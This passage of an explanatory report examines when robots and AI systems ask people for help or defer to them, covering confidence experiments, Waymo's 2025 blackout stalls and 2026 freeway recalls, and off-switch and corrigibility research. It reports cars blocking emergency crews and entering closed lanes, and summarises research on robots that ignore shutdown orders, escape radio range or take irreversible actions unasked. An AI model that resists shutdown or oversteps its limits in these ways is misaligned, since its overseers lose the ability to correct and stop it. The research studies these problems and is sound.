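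One version measured confidence as the probability the classifier assigned to its chosen label. The other used an extra neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. The extra network's confidence was usually high for right answers and low for wrong ones, whereas the classifier's probabilities for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

| Average result for 50 images | Simple probability | Learned self-assessment |
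|---|---|---|
| Times the person took over needlessly | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Mistakes the person let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

The classifier got about 10 of the 50 images wrong in each session. People caught just over half of those mistakes with the simple version and about three-quarters with the self-assessing one. They also reported about 34% more trust in the self-assessing version, a large effect (Cohen's d = 1.93, or almost two standard deviations). In a second round, eight people used a revised method for deciding when to ask, and trust was about 52% higher.

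People missed fewer of the classifier's mistakes and took over less often when they did not need to. They relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as they should when its reports are accurate. Higher trust alone would not be an improvement, since it can lead people to miss mistakes.

Warmsley and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Ingram and colleagues, in which showing an image classifier's confidence did not raise trust. The earlier study used simple probabilities, which may explain the difference. But all 16 participants in the new experiment were engineers and scientists at one company, HRL Laboratories, who had experience with AI. They also saw the classifier's label and confidence after every image, so they could quickly learn which requests to believe. An operator in another building may learn much later, or never, whether a robot's warning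 was right.

### Why people stop listening

Reading and judging a robot's messages takes attention, but the messages can save people the effort of watching the robot, as in the field study with Spot. This depends on whether people trust the messages. If an operator still checks the camera after every "all clear", the reports only add work.

People can stop trusting a robot's frequent messages even when its monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose the monitor raises an alert in 90% of moments with a real problem and 10% of moments without one, and that in familiar conditions 5 moments in 100 involve a problem. Every 100 moments, it then gives an average of 4.5 correct alerts and 9.5 false ones. Only about a third of the alerts deserve a response, so it is sensible for people to learn to ignore most of them.

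If the surroundings change so that 30 moments in 100 involve a problem, the same monitor gives 27 correct alerts and 7 false ones, so nearly 80% of its alerts deserve a response. The alerts look the same as before, and the person may go on ignoring them. Hospital staff face a similar problem, called alarm fatigue, when they hear so many alarms that they stop responding promptly. Tanjim and colleagues warn that a talking cart could make it worse in a noisy emergency room.

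A robot could signal the change by altering its message, for instance by reporting that it has met three blocked routes in ten minutes instead of repeating the usual alert. It could also use a stricter threshold in familiar conditions, but it would then miss more of the few problems that occur there.

The threshold can also be adjusted to the person's responses. In the first round of Warmsley and colleagues' experiment, the classifier asked for help when its confidence was below 50%. The threshold fell by 5 points each time the person ignored a request and rose by 5 each time the person took over without a request. After four ignored requests in a row, the classifier would ask only when its confidence was below 30%.

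This reduces unwanted requests, but it assumes that people ignore requests because they do not need them. An operator who ignored requests because they were busy with another problem would also get fewer afterwards, and would miss some that mattered. A robot could reduce this risk by keeping a fixed threshold for dangerous situations, however often the person ignored its routine questions.

Wrong reports can mislead people until they learn to ignore them, as the random confidence reports did. Warmsley and colleagues cite research showing that unreliable cues can make people's trust less accurate than it would be without them. After a change, a robot may therefore do better to say it has no reliable estimate than to repeat its last one.

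### When conditions change partway through

In most of these experiments, conditions stayed the same throughout the task. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 80%, and the cooking robot never changed how often it spoke. Butchibabu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study a task that changes as people work, and suggest changing the required sequence of blocks partway through. The adaptive rescue robot did change its messages during the task, but it based those changes on the time and what it had already explained, not on unexpected events.

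Conlon and colleagues gave confidence reports only before each task. Their later runs with a cardboard box included an unexpected change, but were only a demonstration.

The sessions were also short. Each cooking trial lasted one minute, each medical exercise five, and each rescue task at most ten. People may find a new robot's messages interesting for a few minutes but tire of them over a month. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies of people working with AI and calls for longer studies in real workplaces. It also recommends that systems help people judge when to rely on them without adding to their burden.

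Research on human teams suggests that habits formed over a longer period could matter. *Team coordination dynamics* tested how teams handled unexpected "roadblocks" during a task. Some teams kept the same members for a second session, while others were newly mixed. The mixed teams adapted better, even though their members had less experience working together. Someone who has supervised the same robot for months may have similarly fixed habits about which messages to read, but none of the robot experiments lasted long enough to show whether those habits persist after a change.

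## What happens when many robots ask for help at once?

Most of the experiments so far involved one robot and one person or a small team. Commercial operators usually share one small remote staff across a whole fleet. This works when the robots need help at different times. A change that affects all of them at once can produce more requests than the staff can answer, even if every request is reasonable.

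### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo operated about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city.

Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a confirmation request to remote staff before it crosses. The staff advise the car on the safest action but do not drive it. The car then normally goes ahead.

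The cars crossed most dark signals successfully. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports more than 7,000 crossings that day. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. That is roughly eight crossings per car. But the confirmation requests came in a burst, the staff fell behind, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

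Videos showed cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on, some in the middle. One resident told Fortune that five had crowded the intersection outside his apartment. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, officials told a city hearing that at least three cars had obstructed emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its phone line for emergency crews.

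Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road. Waymo suspended service that evening, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

### Waymo's remedy and its critics

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars and was now adapting them to its current scale. Its main remedy was to send the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark signals "more decisively". A car cannot determine from one dark signal whether the fault is local, but information that the whole district has lost power reduces its need to request confirmation.

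This addresses the cause of the surge only for power cuts. An earthquake or a flood could lead every car to send a different kind of question, and the staff would fall behind again.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, blamed Waymo's operations more than its software. He told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and that it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Waymo responded by changing when its cars ask for help, which suggests that their software was part of the problem too.

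Two state agencies, the CPUC and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), looked into the outage. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, the DMV was drafting rules on the safety, accountability and responsiveness of remote drivers. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets passed a certain size. Cummings also called for backup remote staff in case of a catastrophic failure.

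The CPUC questioned Waymo at a conference in January 2026. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged "a small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo said again that a backlog of requests had caused the delays, but did not disclose how many cars had stalled. In written comments to the CPUC, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, used stoppage data from Waymo and three reports of cars affecting the fire department. It noted that the city's own records could not show the full effect on emergency services.

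Neither state agency seems to have published a final finding on the outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city supervisors questioned Waymo again in March, and that one described fire trucks and buses "stuck behind helpless Waymos". Later, after robotaxis had blocked emergency crews, Texas adopted rules that require robotaxi companies to hold a licence and prepare emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

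### An invented example with 100 robots

Suppose a company has 100 robots and five remote staff. Each robot sends one request an hour, and each answer takes one minute. On average, about 1.7 requests arrive per minute and the staff can answer five, so they are busy a third of the time. If the robots run into trouble independently, more than five requests will arrive in less than 1% of minutes.

Now a power cut raises the rate to six requests per robot per hour. Ten requests arrive each minute, and the staff still answer five. After half an hour, 150 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 30 minutes for an answer. If the power came back at that moment, the staff would need 45 minutes rather than 30 to clear the backlog, because ordinary requests would keep arriving.

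The figure of 150 is based on the assumption that robots keep working and sending new requests while their earlier ones wait. If a robot instead stops until it gets an answer, it sends no new requests, so the queue levels off. This happens when about 50 robots are working, because 50 robots sending six requests an hour each produce the five per minute that the staff can handle. The other 50 are stopped, so each robot spends about ten minutes waiting for every ten minutes it works.

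| Time since the change | Robots standing still |
|---|---|
| Before it | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 32 |
| 30 minutes | 48 |

These figures support Koopman's point about suspending the service early, because a manager who parks the fleet after five minutes has 21 stopped robots to deal with instead of 48.

Six questions an hour would be a minor nuisance from one robot with its own helper. The same rule fails for the fleet because the requests are correlated, meaning one cause makes many robots ask at the same time. A company will miss this if it plans staffing from the average number of requests or tests its robots one at a time.

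The ask-or-act threshold has the same gap, because in a fleet each question also delays every robot further back in the queue. A designer could count the current waiting time against asking, so that robots ask less when the queue is long. But the queue is longest just after an unfamiliar change, when a robot's own judgement is least reliable, so robots that ask less at such times also need a safe way to do nothing.

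### Ways to handle a surge

The table applies four remedies to the same invented example.

| Remedy | Result during the surge | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve staff instead of five | They keep up, and are busy 83% of the time | They are busy only 14% of the time on a normal day |
| Answer urgent requests first | If one request in ten is urgent, those wait about 12 seconds | The backlog of other requests grows as fast as before |
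| Give one answer to many robots | If this settles 80% of the extra requests, five staff are busy two-thirds of the time | A wrong answer reaches every robot |
| Wait in a safe place | The queue is as long, but the robots block nobody | The robots need room to pull over, and their work stops |

Spare staff are expensive because they are idle most of the time. A company could instead train other employees to help in an emergency, but they would have to start within minutes.

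Ranking requests takes few resources but is harder than it sounds. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free one particular car before the cars behind it can move, and they cannot plan this if their software treats each car separately. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry. Before Waymo had explained the outage, he speculated that such systems can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. In the invented example, this could happen if one answer in three went to a robot that was still blocked and had to ask again, because five staff would then settle only 3.3 requests per minute instead of five.

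A shared answer suits a surge of requests because many of the robots are asking the same thing. Waymo's outage information works similarly, but it reaches the cars before they ask. A shared answer can be wrong at intersections that differ from the rest. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating a dark signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. A shared answer therefore needs exceptions that each car can recognize for itself.

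The harm a backlog causes depends on what each car does while it waits. Smith applies a widely used scale of driving automation, on which a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe condition without human help. He argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits. A car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3. On this view, Waymo's cars needed remote staff more than their reputation for driving themselves suggests.

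### Lost contact

A robot may also get no answer because its request never arrives. The power cut disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and experts told Axios they at first suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff. In its later account, Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention lost contact.

The two failures look the same from the street but need different remedies. Extra staff, better ranking and shared answers don't help a robot that cannot receive messages. It needs a second connection, such as another phone network or a satellite link, or a fallback that works without a connection. More staff also wouldn't help in a third possible case that Smith raises, where staff get through to the car but it rejects everything they recommend as unsafe.

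Information about a change also has to reach the robots while they still have a connection. A car could partly get around this by inferring the change from what it sees, such as an area-wide power outage after three dark traffic signals in a row.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Companies publish few figures on remote help, and these tend to describe ordinary days. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, cites Korea Times figures on delivery robots in Seoul. After two years of service, the robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human help. Interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of their original number. One operator could supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start.

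The percentage is based on distance travelled rather than time, so a robot's ten-minute wait at a kerb hardly affects it.

The number of robots per operator has risen by about the same factor as interventions per robot have fallen, so each operator is probably about as busy as before. But the company now depends on the low intervention rate. If heavy snow pushed every robot back to its original rate, each operator would get about eight times as many requests as usual. The ratio of 20 robots to one operator, the same as in the invented example, leaves at most three minutes of help per robot per hour, even if the requests are perfectly spaced.

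Serve Robotics has more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States. According to Rojas, the company announced in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut supervisor interventions by a third in its early rollout and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. Without the original intervention rate, we can't tell from this how many robots one supervisor can handle.

Waymo's blog post about the outage doesn't include the number of confirmation requests or the number of staff on duty, and both are needed to work out how large a surge the company could absorb. Waymo's fleet grew from just over 2,500 cars nationwide at the time of the outage to 4,488 in November 2026. If each car asked as often as before, the same number of staff would have nearly 80% more requests to answer.

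### Cars that drove into closed lanes

In 2026 Waymo had nearly the opposite problem when its cars repeatedly entered freeway lanes closed for construction, apparently without detecting that anything was wrong. The table combines two federal recalls, one from June and one from November.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps |
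| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents involving closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, gives two causes for the spring incidents. The cars failed to recognize the construction zone, "and/or" they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid something it rated as more dangerous. The report does not give the share of incidents due to each cause or mention any car asking for help.

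Waymo updated the software on all the affected cars between 16 and 29 June. The new version was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that had already entered a zone. That assistance can limit the harm, but a question would have been most useful before the car entered.

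The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, summarizes the November recall documents, which cover 4,488 vehicles and report no collisions or injuries in closed lanes. Waymo released an update to reduce the problem on 6 November, but three more cars entered a closed lane on 9 November. (The DMV says three cars entered one on 5 November, which may be the same event under another date.) Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes and links to the federal report, which describes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

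Both descriptions suggest that the cars missed the change or gave it too little weight, rather than asking for help too late. Neither Wilkins nor Rivers reports a request, though a car could have sent one. A lower threshold for asking would probably not have helped much if the cars were as confident in their mistake as the kitchen robot that put the wrong bowl in the oven.

Outside information could help in such cases, as it did with the power cut. Waymo's June remedy included changes to better identify planned construction zones so that cars could avoid them. Information from the fleet itself could also help. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May, presumably because they all ran similar software. A monitor that compared cars could have raised an alarm after the first one or two drove through a row of cones, even though no car had asked for help.

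### Police officers and the freeway ban

The second November recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Unlike a car that misses a closed lane, this one had recognized the unusual situation, but it apparently stopped treating the officer's signal as binding once it lost sight of the officer. It would be sensible for a car to request confirmation, or stay put, when it loses sight of someone giving it instructions. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

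Also in early November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic behind them. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until an officer blocked its way.

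The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November. It called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and fixes, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). To lift the ban, Waymo must prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This condition does not address how often the cars ask for help.

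Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, though it continued to test there with trained specialists behind the wheel. At the end of November, it was still working on a fix for closed lanes, and its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

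## When should a robot defer to a person, and when act alone?

When a robot asks a person to confirm an action, the person can block it. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have worked out when a robot achieves more by letting people do this. It depends on how sure the robot is about what people want and how often people judge wrongly. A change in the task or surroundings can affect both.

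### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action. The robot aims for the best result for the person, but it does not know exactly how much the person would value the action. It can act without consulting the person. It can propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

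Suppose an action is worth +10 if the person wants it and −10 if they do not. The person wants it 99% of the time in familiar conditions, but only 60% of the time after a change.

| | Familiar conditions | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 9.8 | 2 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 9.9 | 6 |
| Gain from deferring | 0.1 | 4 |

In familiar conditions, the robot has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 10 if it acts at once, for an average of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. If it defers, the person blocks the unwanted actions, so the robot avoids the loss and the average rises to 9.9. Deferring helps far more after conditions change, because the person has many more mistakes to block.

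Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always judges correctly. It gains by deferring whenever the action might be either good or bad for the person, even if the robot is fairly sure which. They compare this gain to the value of information, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is a good idea.

The basic game assigns no loss to using the person's time. If each interruption instead counts as a loss of 1, deferring yields 8.9 in familiar conditions, less than acting at once, but still yields 5 after the change. The ask-or-act threshold involves the same trade-off.

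A robot's doubt should rise when conditions change and fall when they become familiar again. Programming it to be very unsure at all times could make it defer more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies achieves less for people, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### When the person can be wrong

People also make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, they block some wanted actions and approve some unwanted ones. Deferring then yields:

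familiar conditions: 9.9 − 10e

after the change: 6 − 10e

If a mistake by either would be equally harmful, deferring to a person is better than acting alone when the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. For a robot that is wrong 1% of the time in familiar conditions, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the robot's error rate rises to 40% after its task or surroundings change, deferring is better as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time.

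Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. An adult passenger could use the switch sensibly.

As with the ask-or-act threshold, an out-of-date figure can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the robot still uses the figure of 99% after the change, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates 9.4 for deferring and 9.8 for acting, so it acts. Acting actually yields 2, whereas deferring would have yielded 5.5.

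People may also err more often when a decision is close than when a great deal is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a simple threshold for this case. The robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The robot does at least as well by deferring if:

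|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With β = 2 and σ = 4, the limit is 4, so a robot that expects the action to be worth 10 would act alone. If a change doubles the uncertainty σ to 8, the limit rises to 16 and the same robot should defer. In general, the limit quadruples when σ doubles and halves when β doubles.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small share of misleading answers can defeat the argument for deferring when a machine is confident. In one example, an AI assistant estimates that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. Answers can mislead because the assistant mishears them or because people misreport what they want,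 sometimes even to themselves.

Neth also separates deferring from learning. An assistant that defers must accept a "no", whereas one that only learns from the answer can still book the hotel. If 2% of answers are misleading, learning from them does no harm, but the assistant would book the hotel no matter what the user said. A designer therefore has to decide whether a refusal is binding. If it isn't, asking for confirmation may give the person a false sense of control.

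The original argument was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's wishes correctly in advance. Neth objects that once people can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs about their wishes, and those beliefs may be just as hard to specify.

### Obedience and a wrong model of people's wishes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of an outcome, then picks the action that best fits its estimate.

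A robot with an accurate model of a person provably does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. If the person sometimes gives poor orders, the robot does better, but only by disobeying some orders. The more mistakes the person makes, the more they eventually gain from such a robot, but the robot also takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less informative.

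The results change when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, some robots' models included irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones. These robots obeyed more often than they would have with the right model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

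A change can create this second problem. Suppose a cleaning robot's model covers tidiness and speed but not noise, and then the family has a baby. When a parent orders the robot to stop vacuuming at noon, nothing in its model explains the order, so the robot may treat it as a mistake and keep vacuuming.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to detect features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it infers the preferences that best explain that order alone, then checks whether those preferences would lead it to choose the action it was ordered to take. They nearly always do when the model is adequate. If they often do not, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

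The simulated person's wishes never changed, and the trial took place only at the start. A robot in a home would need to repeat the trial after signs of a change, such as several orders in a row that do not fit its model. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

An error in the robot's software can be worse than a missing feature. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses a robot with a 10% chance of a reversed sign in the formula for its goals, which would make it score a serious loss as a large gain. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a robot learns what a person wants from their behaviour.) Ordering the faulty robot to shut down does not help, because it calculates that it should continue.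 The average result is negative whatever the person does.

If the robot is built to obey a shutdown order regardless of its calculations, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the order works, as a mobile robot might by driving out of radio range. Carey recommends making shutdown depend on one small, verified part of the system instead of on the robot's whole model of human wishes.

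### Who has the better information?

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone without loss. A robot can therefore always defer to a rational, better-informed person, and never needs to defer to a less-informed person.

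A person and a robot often each know something the other doesn't. In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old system** | +3 | −5 |
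| **Computer runs the new system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" without saying which code it has, the person's best policy is to approve only on the new system, which gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the new code and runs the old code at once, since a mistake with the old code loses only 1.

The assistant could instead tell the person which code it has. The person would then approve only the matching combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could defer every time. A confirmation request is therefore more useful when the robot adds what it has observed. "I see water ahead and cannot measure its depth. Shall I cross?" gives the operator more information than "Shall I cross?"

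More communication can sometimes lead to less deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one extra possible message makes it wait for approval less often in the best joint strategy. The person does at least as well, but the change could disappoint a designer who values human control for its own sake.

Agrawal and colleagues show that robots that would each defer to a person when alone may not defer as a group. If the values of their actions simply add up, the group defers whenever each member would, but it may not if the actions affect one another. Testing each robot by itself therefore might not show how a fleet will behave.

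### When waiting does harm

Suppose that in the invented example a wanted action loses one point of value for every second of delay. In familiar conditions, waiting for a person who makes no mistakes is then worthwhile for only a tenth of a second, but after the change it is worthwhile for more than six seconds. Even six seconds is too long if a child runs in front of a car, and the UN's lane-keeping rules do not require the car to wait for its driver in such an emergency.

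A robot that has lost contact cannot defer to a person. In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) describe a disaster robot that an operator drives remotely while the connection is good. When the connection weakens, the robot may have to do more by itself to continue the rescue. The operator can still influence what it does by setting limits beforehand, such as letting it retrace its route but not enter a new room.

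Even with a good connection, working conditions may impair the operator's judgment. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* describes how workers at the Fukushima nuclear plant controlled robots for many hours in protective suits, after only brief training and while radiation alarms went off. The robots had some autonomous capabilities, but a lack of trust in them led to purely manual control.

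Good automation can also leave people less prepared to take over. Reinmund and colleagues cite Endsley's "automation conundrum": the more reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take manual control when needed. People who only supervise also get less practice at the job itself.

This is hard to detect. Suppose the operator in the invented example gets used to approving every request. In familiar conditions, approving is right 99% of the time, so the operator looks like an excellent supervisor, even though the robot would do just as well without asking. After the change, approving is right only 60% of the time, and the robot gets 2 instead of the 6 it would get if the operator judged each request carefully. A company could check for this by occasionally sending operators a practice request that they should refuse.

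*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes an assistant that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would need so much attention that it would be nearly useless. Asking about a whole plan at once means fewer questions, but people find long plans harder to judge and will make more mistakes.

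### Irreversible actions and unsafe stops

A robot has more reason to defer when nobody can undo its mistake. Suppose an unwanted action counts as −100 instead of −10. In familiar conditions, acting at once still yields 8.9, but deferring is better if the person errs less than about 9% of the time, up from 1% with the smaller penalty.

After the change, acting alone would yield −34, so the robot should not act without approval. Deferring yields 6 − 46e, where e is the person's error rate, so the yield is negative if the person errs more than 13% of the time. In that case, the robot should leave the action undone and seek better information. A robot that only compared its own reliability with the person's would miss this option.

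Neth warns that a confident machine may not ask for approval even when its action is irreversible. In an example he takes from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a plan to stop climate change turns the sky orange forever. An AI system that is almost sure people would accept this might go ahead without asking, and even one such mistake would be unacceptable. A designer can avoid relying on the system's confidence by requiring human approval for a fixed list of irreversible actions.

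Stopping can also do harm. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and Waymo's cars blocked emergency crews while the cars waited for answers. Reinmund and colleagues point out that a care robot with too little autonomy could cause a person to miss their medication. The original off-switch game gives switching off a value of 0, but in Garber and colleagues' version, the value can vary with the situation.

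Suppose that after the change, stopping counts as −8 because the robot is blocking a fire exit, and an unwanted action counts as −10 again. Deferring to a person who always chooses the better option now yields only 2.8, compared with 2 for acting alone. The robot should act alone if the person errs more than about 7% of the time, whereas the limit was 40% when stopping did no harm.

A stop command should take the robot to a safe state, which may mean landing, putting down a load or leaving a doorway first. Separating "stop" from "don't do that" also helps. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that if a person can reject a proposal only by switching the robot off, a robot with other useful actions has a reason to ignore the switch-off command and propose something else. Letting the person answer "wait" removes that reason, because they can refuse one action without ending the job.

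### Approval, veto or report

A designer has to decide what the robot should do when a person doesn't respond. A robot that needs approval will wait, while one that acts unless vetoed will go ahead. If the robot reports only after acting, the person can only correct the result.

The table applies these designs to the invented example, on the assumptions that the person answers half the requests in time, that those answers are correct, and that stopping is harmless.

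| Design | Familiar conditions | After the change | After the change, if a mistake counts as −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | 4.95 | 3 | 3 |
| Action unless vetoed | 9.85 | 4 | −14 |
| Report afterwards | 9.8 | 2 | −34 |

In familiar conditions, requiring approval wastes almost half the possible benefit, because the robot does nothing whenever the person is busy. Letting the person veto the robot's actions works better in those conditions, and remains slightly better after conditions change if mistakes are moderate. If mistakes are severe, only requiring approval gives a positive result.

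Reporting afterwards becomes much more attractive if people can undo mistakes. If an unwanted action counts as −1 instead of −10 because the person can reverse it later, reporting afterwards yields 5.6 after the change, while requiring approval still yields 3. The person can also read the report when they have time. Reporting afterwards suits a robot that might put books on the wrong shelf, but not one that might throw them away.

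In familiar conditions, a robot could act unless the operator vetoes its plan, then switch to requiring approval after an alarm. It would have to announce the switch clearly, because an operator who thinks that silence still means "go ahead" could leave the robot waiting. It would be more dangerous if the operator believed the robot was waiting for approval and it acted without it.

### When both sides can take control

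In a mixed-initiative design, both the robot and the operator can change the robot's level of autonomy, whereas approval and veto apply to single actions. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* tests such a design with a program that can switch a robot between manual driving and autonomous navigation. The program switches based on how well the robot is progressing, using rules drawn from expert knowledge and limited information about the situation. The operator can also switch at any time.

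The researchers ran two experiments modelled on disaster response, one with a simulated robot and one with a real one. Navigation was better when only the operator could switch modes than when the robot had a single mode, such as manual driving throughout. In the simulated experiment, letting the program switch modes as well improved navigation further. Operators also did better on a mentally demanding second task and had a lower workload.

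In the experiment with the real robot, the program did not account for enough of the context, and it sometimes competed with the operator for control. For example, an operator might slow down to look at a possible victim, and a program that measures only progress could wrongly treat this as poor driving and take over. The operator would then have to take control back, perhaps repeatedly.

Communication could reduce conflicts over control. The robot could suggest switching control and wait for the operator to respond, as some earlier systems did, or announce the switch a few seconds in advance so the operator could refuse. It could also treat an operator's decision to take back control as evidence that its measure of progress does not fit the current task. A robot that loses contact or faces an imminent collision would still need authority to switch by itself.

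### Who is responsible after control changes hands?

When control moves between a person and a robot, as it does under variable autonomy, it can be hard to decide who is responsible for an accident. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on variable autonomy and found that few, if any, studies had connected it with responsibility. They ask in which surroundings and social settings variable autonomy is appropriate, who might be harmed and how, and who should be accountable if control can change unexpectedly. They also found no qualitative evidence about people's experiences with these robots.

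Under a veto design, a robot acts unless its operator objects. If the operator has five seconds to object and is helping another robot, they have no real chance to assess the action, but the company could later argue that they allowed it. Holding the operator responsible would be fair only if they had enough time, relevant information and a working way to intervene.

Shared control also makes collisions harder to explain. If a robot hits something after an operator steers left and the software corrects the path to the right, neither input alone explains the collision. A record of both inputs, every change of control and every message on the operator's screen would help investigators work out what happened. The company needs to decide before deployment who should be in charge, because the record would not settle that.

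Giving a robot more autonomy does not automatically relieve people of work or responsibility. Reinmund and colleagues cite Bradshaw and colleagues, who argue that autonomous systems often create new and mentally demanding tasks for their operators. They also cite Shneiderman, who argues that a system can combine high automation with high human control. For example, a robot could plan its own route but show it in advance and accept changes at any point.

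### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override or disregard its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state. The design should also help them stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. The measures must suit the risk, the level of autonomy and the context, so most designers can still choose whether a person approves actions in advance, can veto them, or receives reports afterwards.

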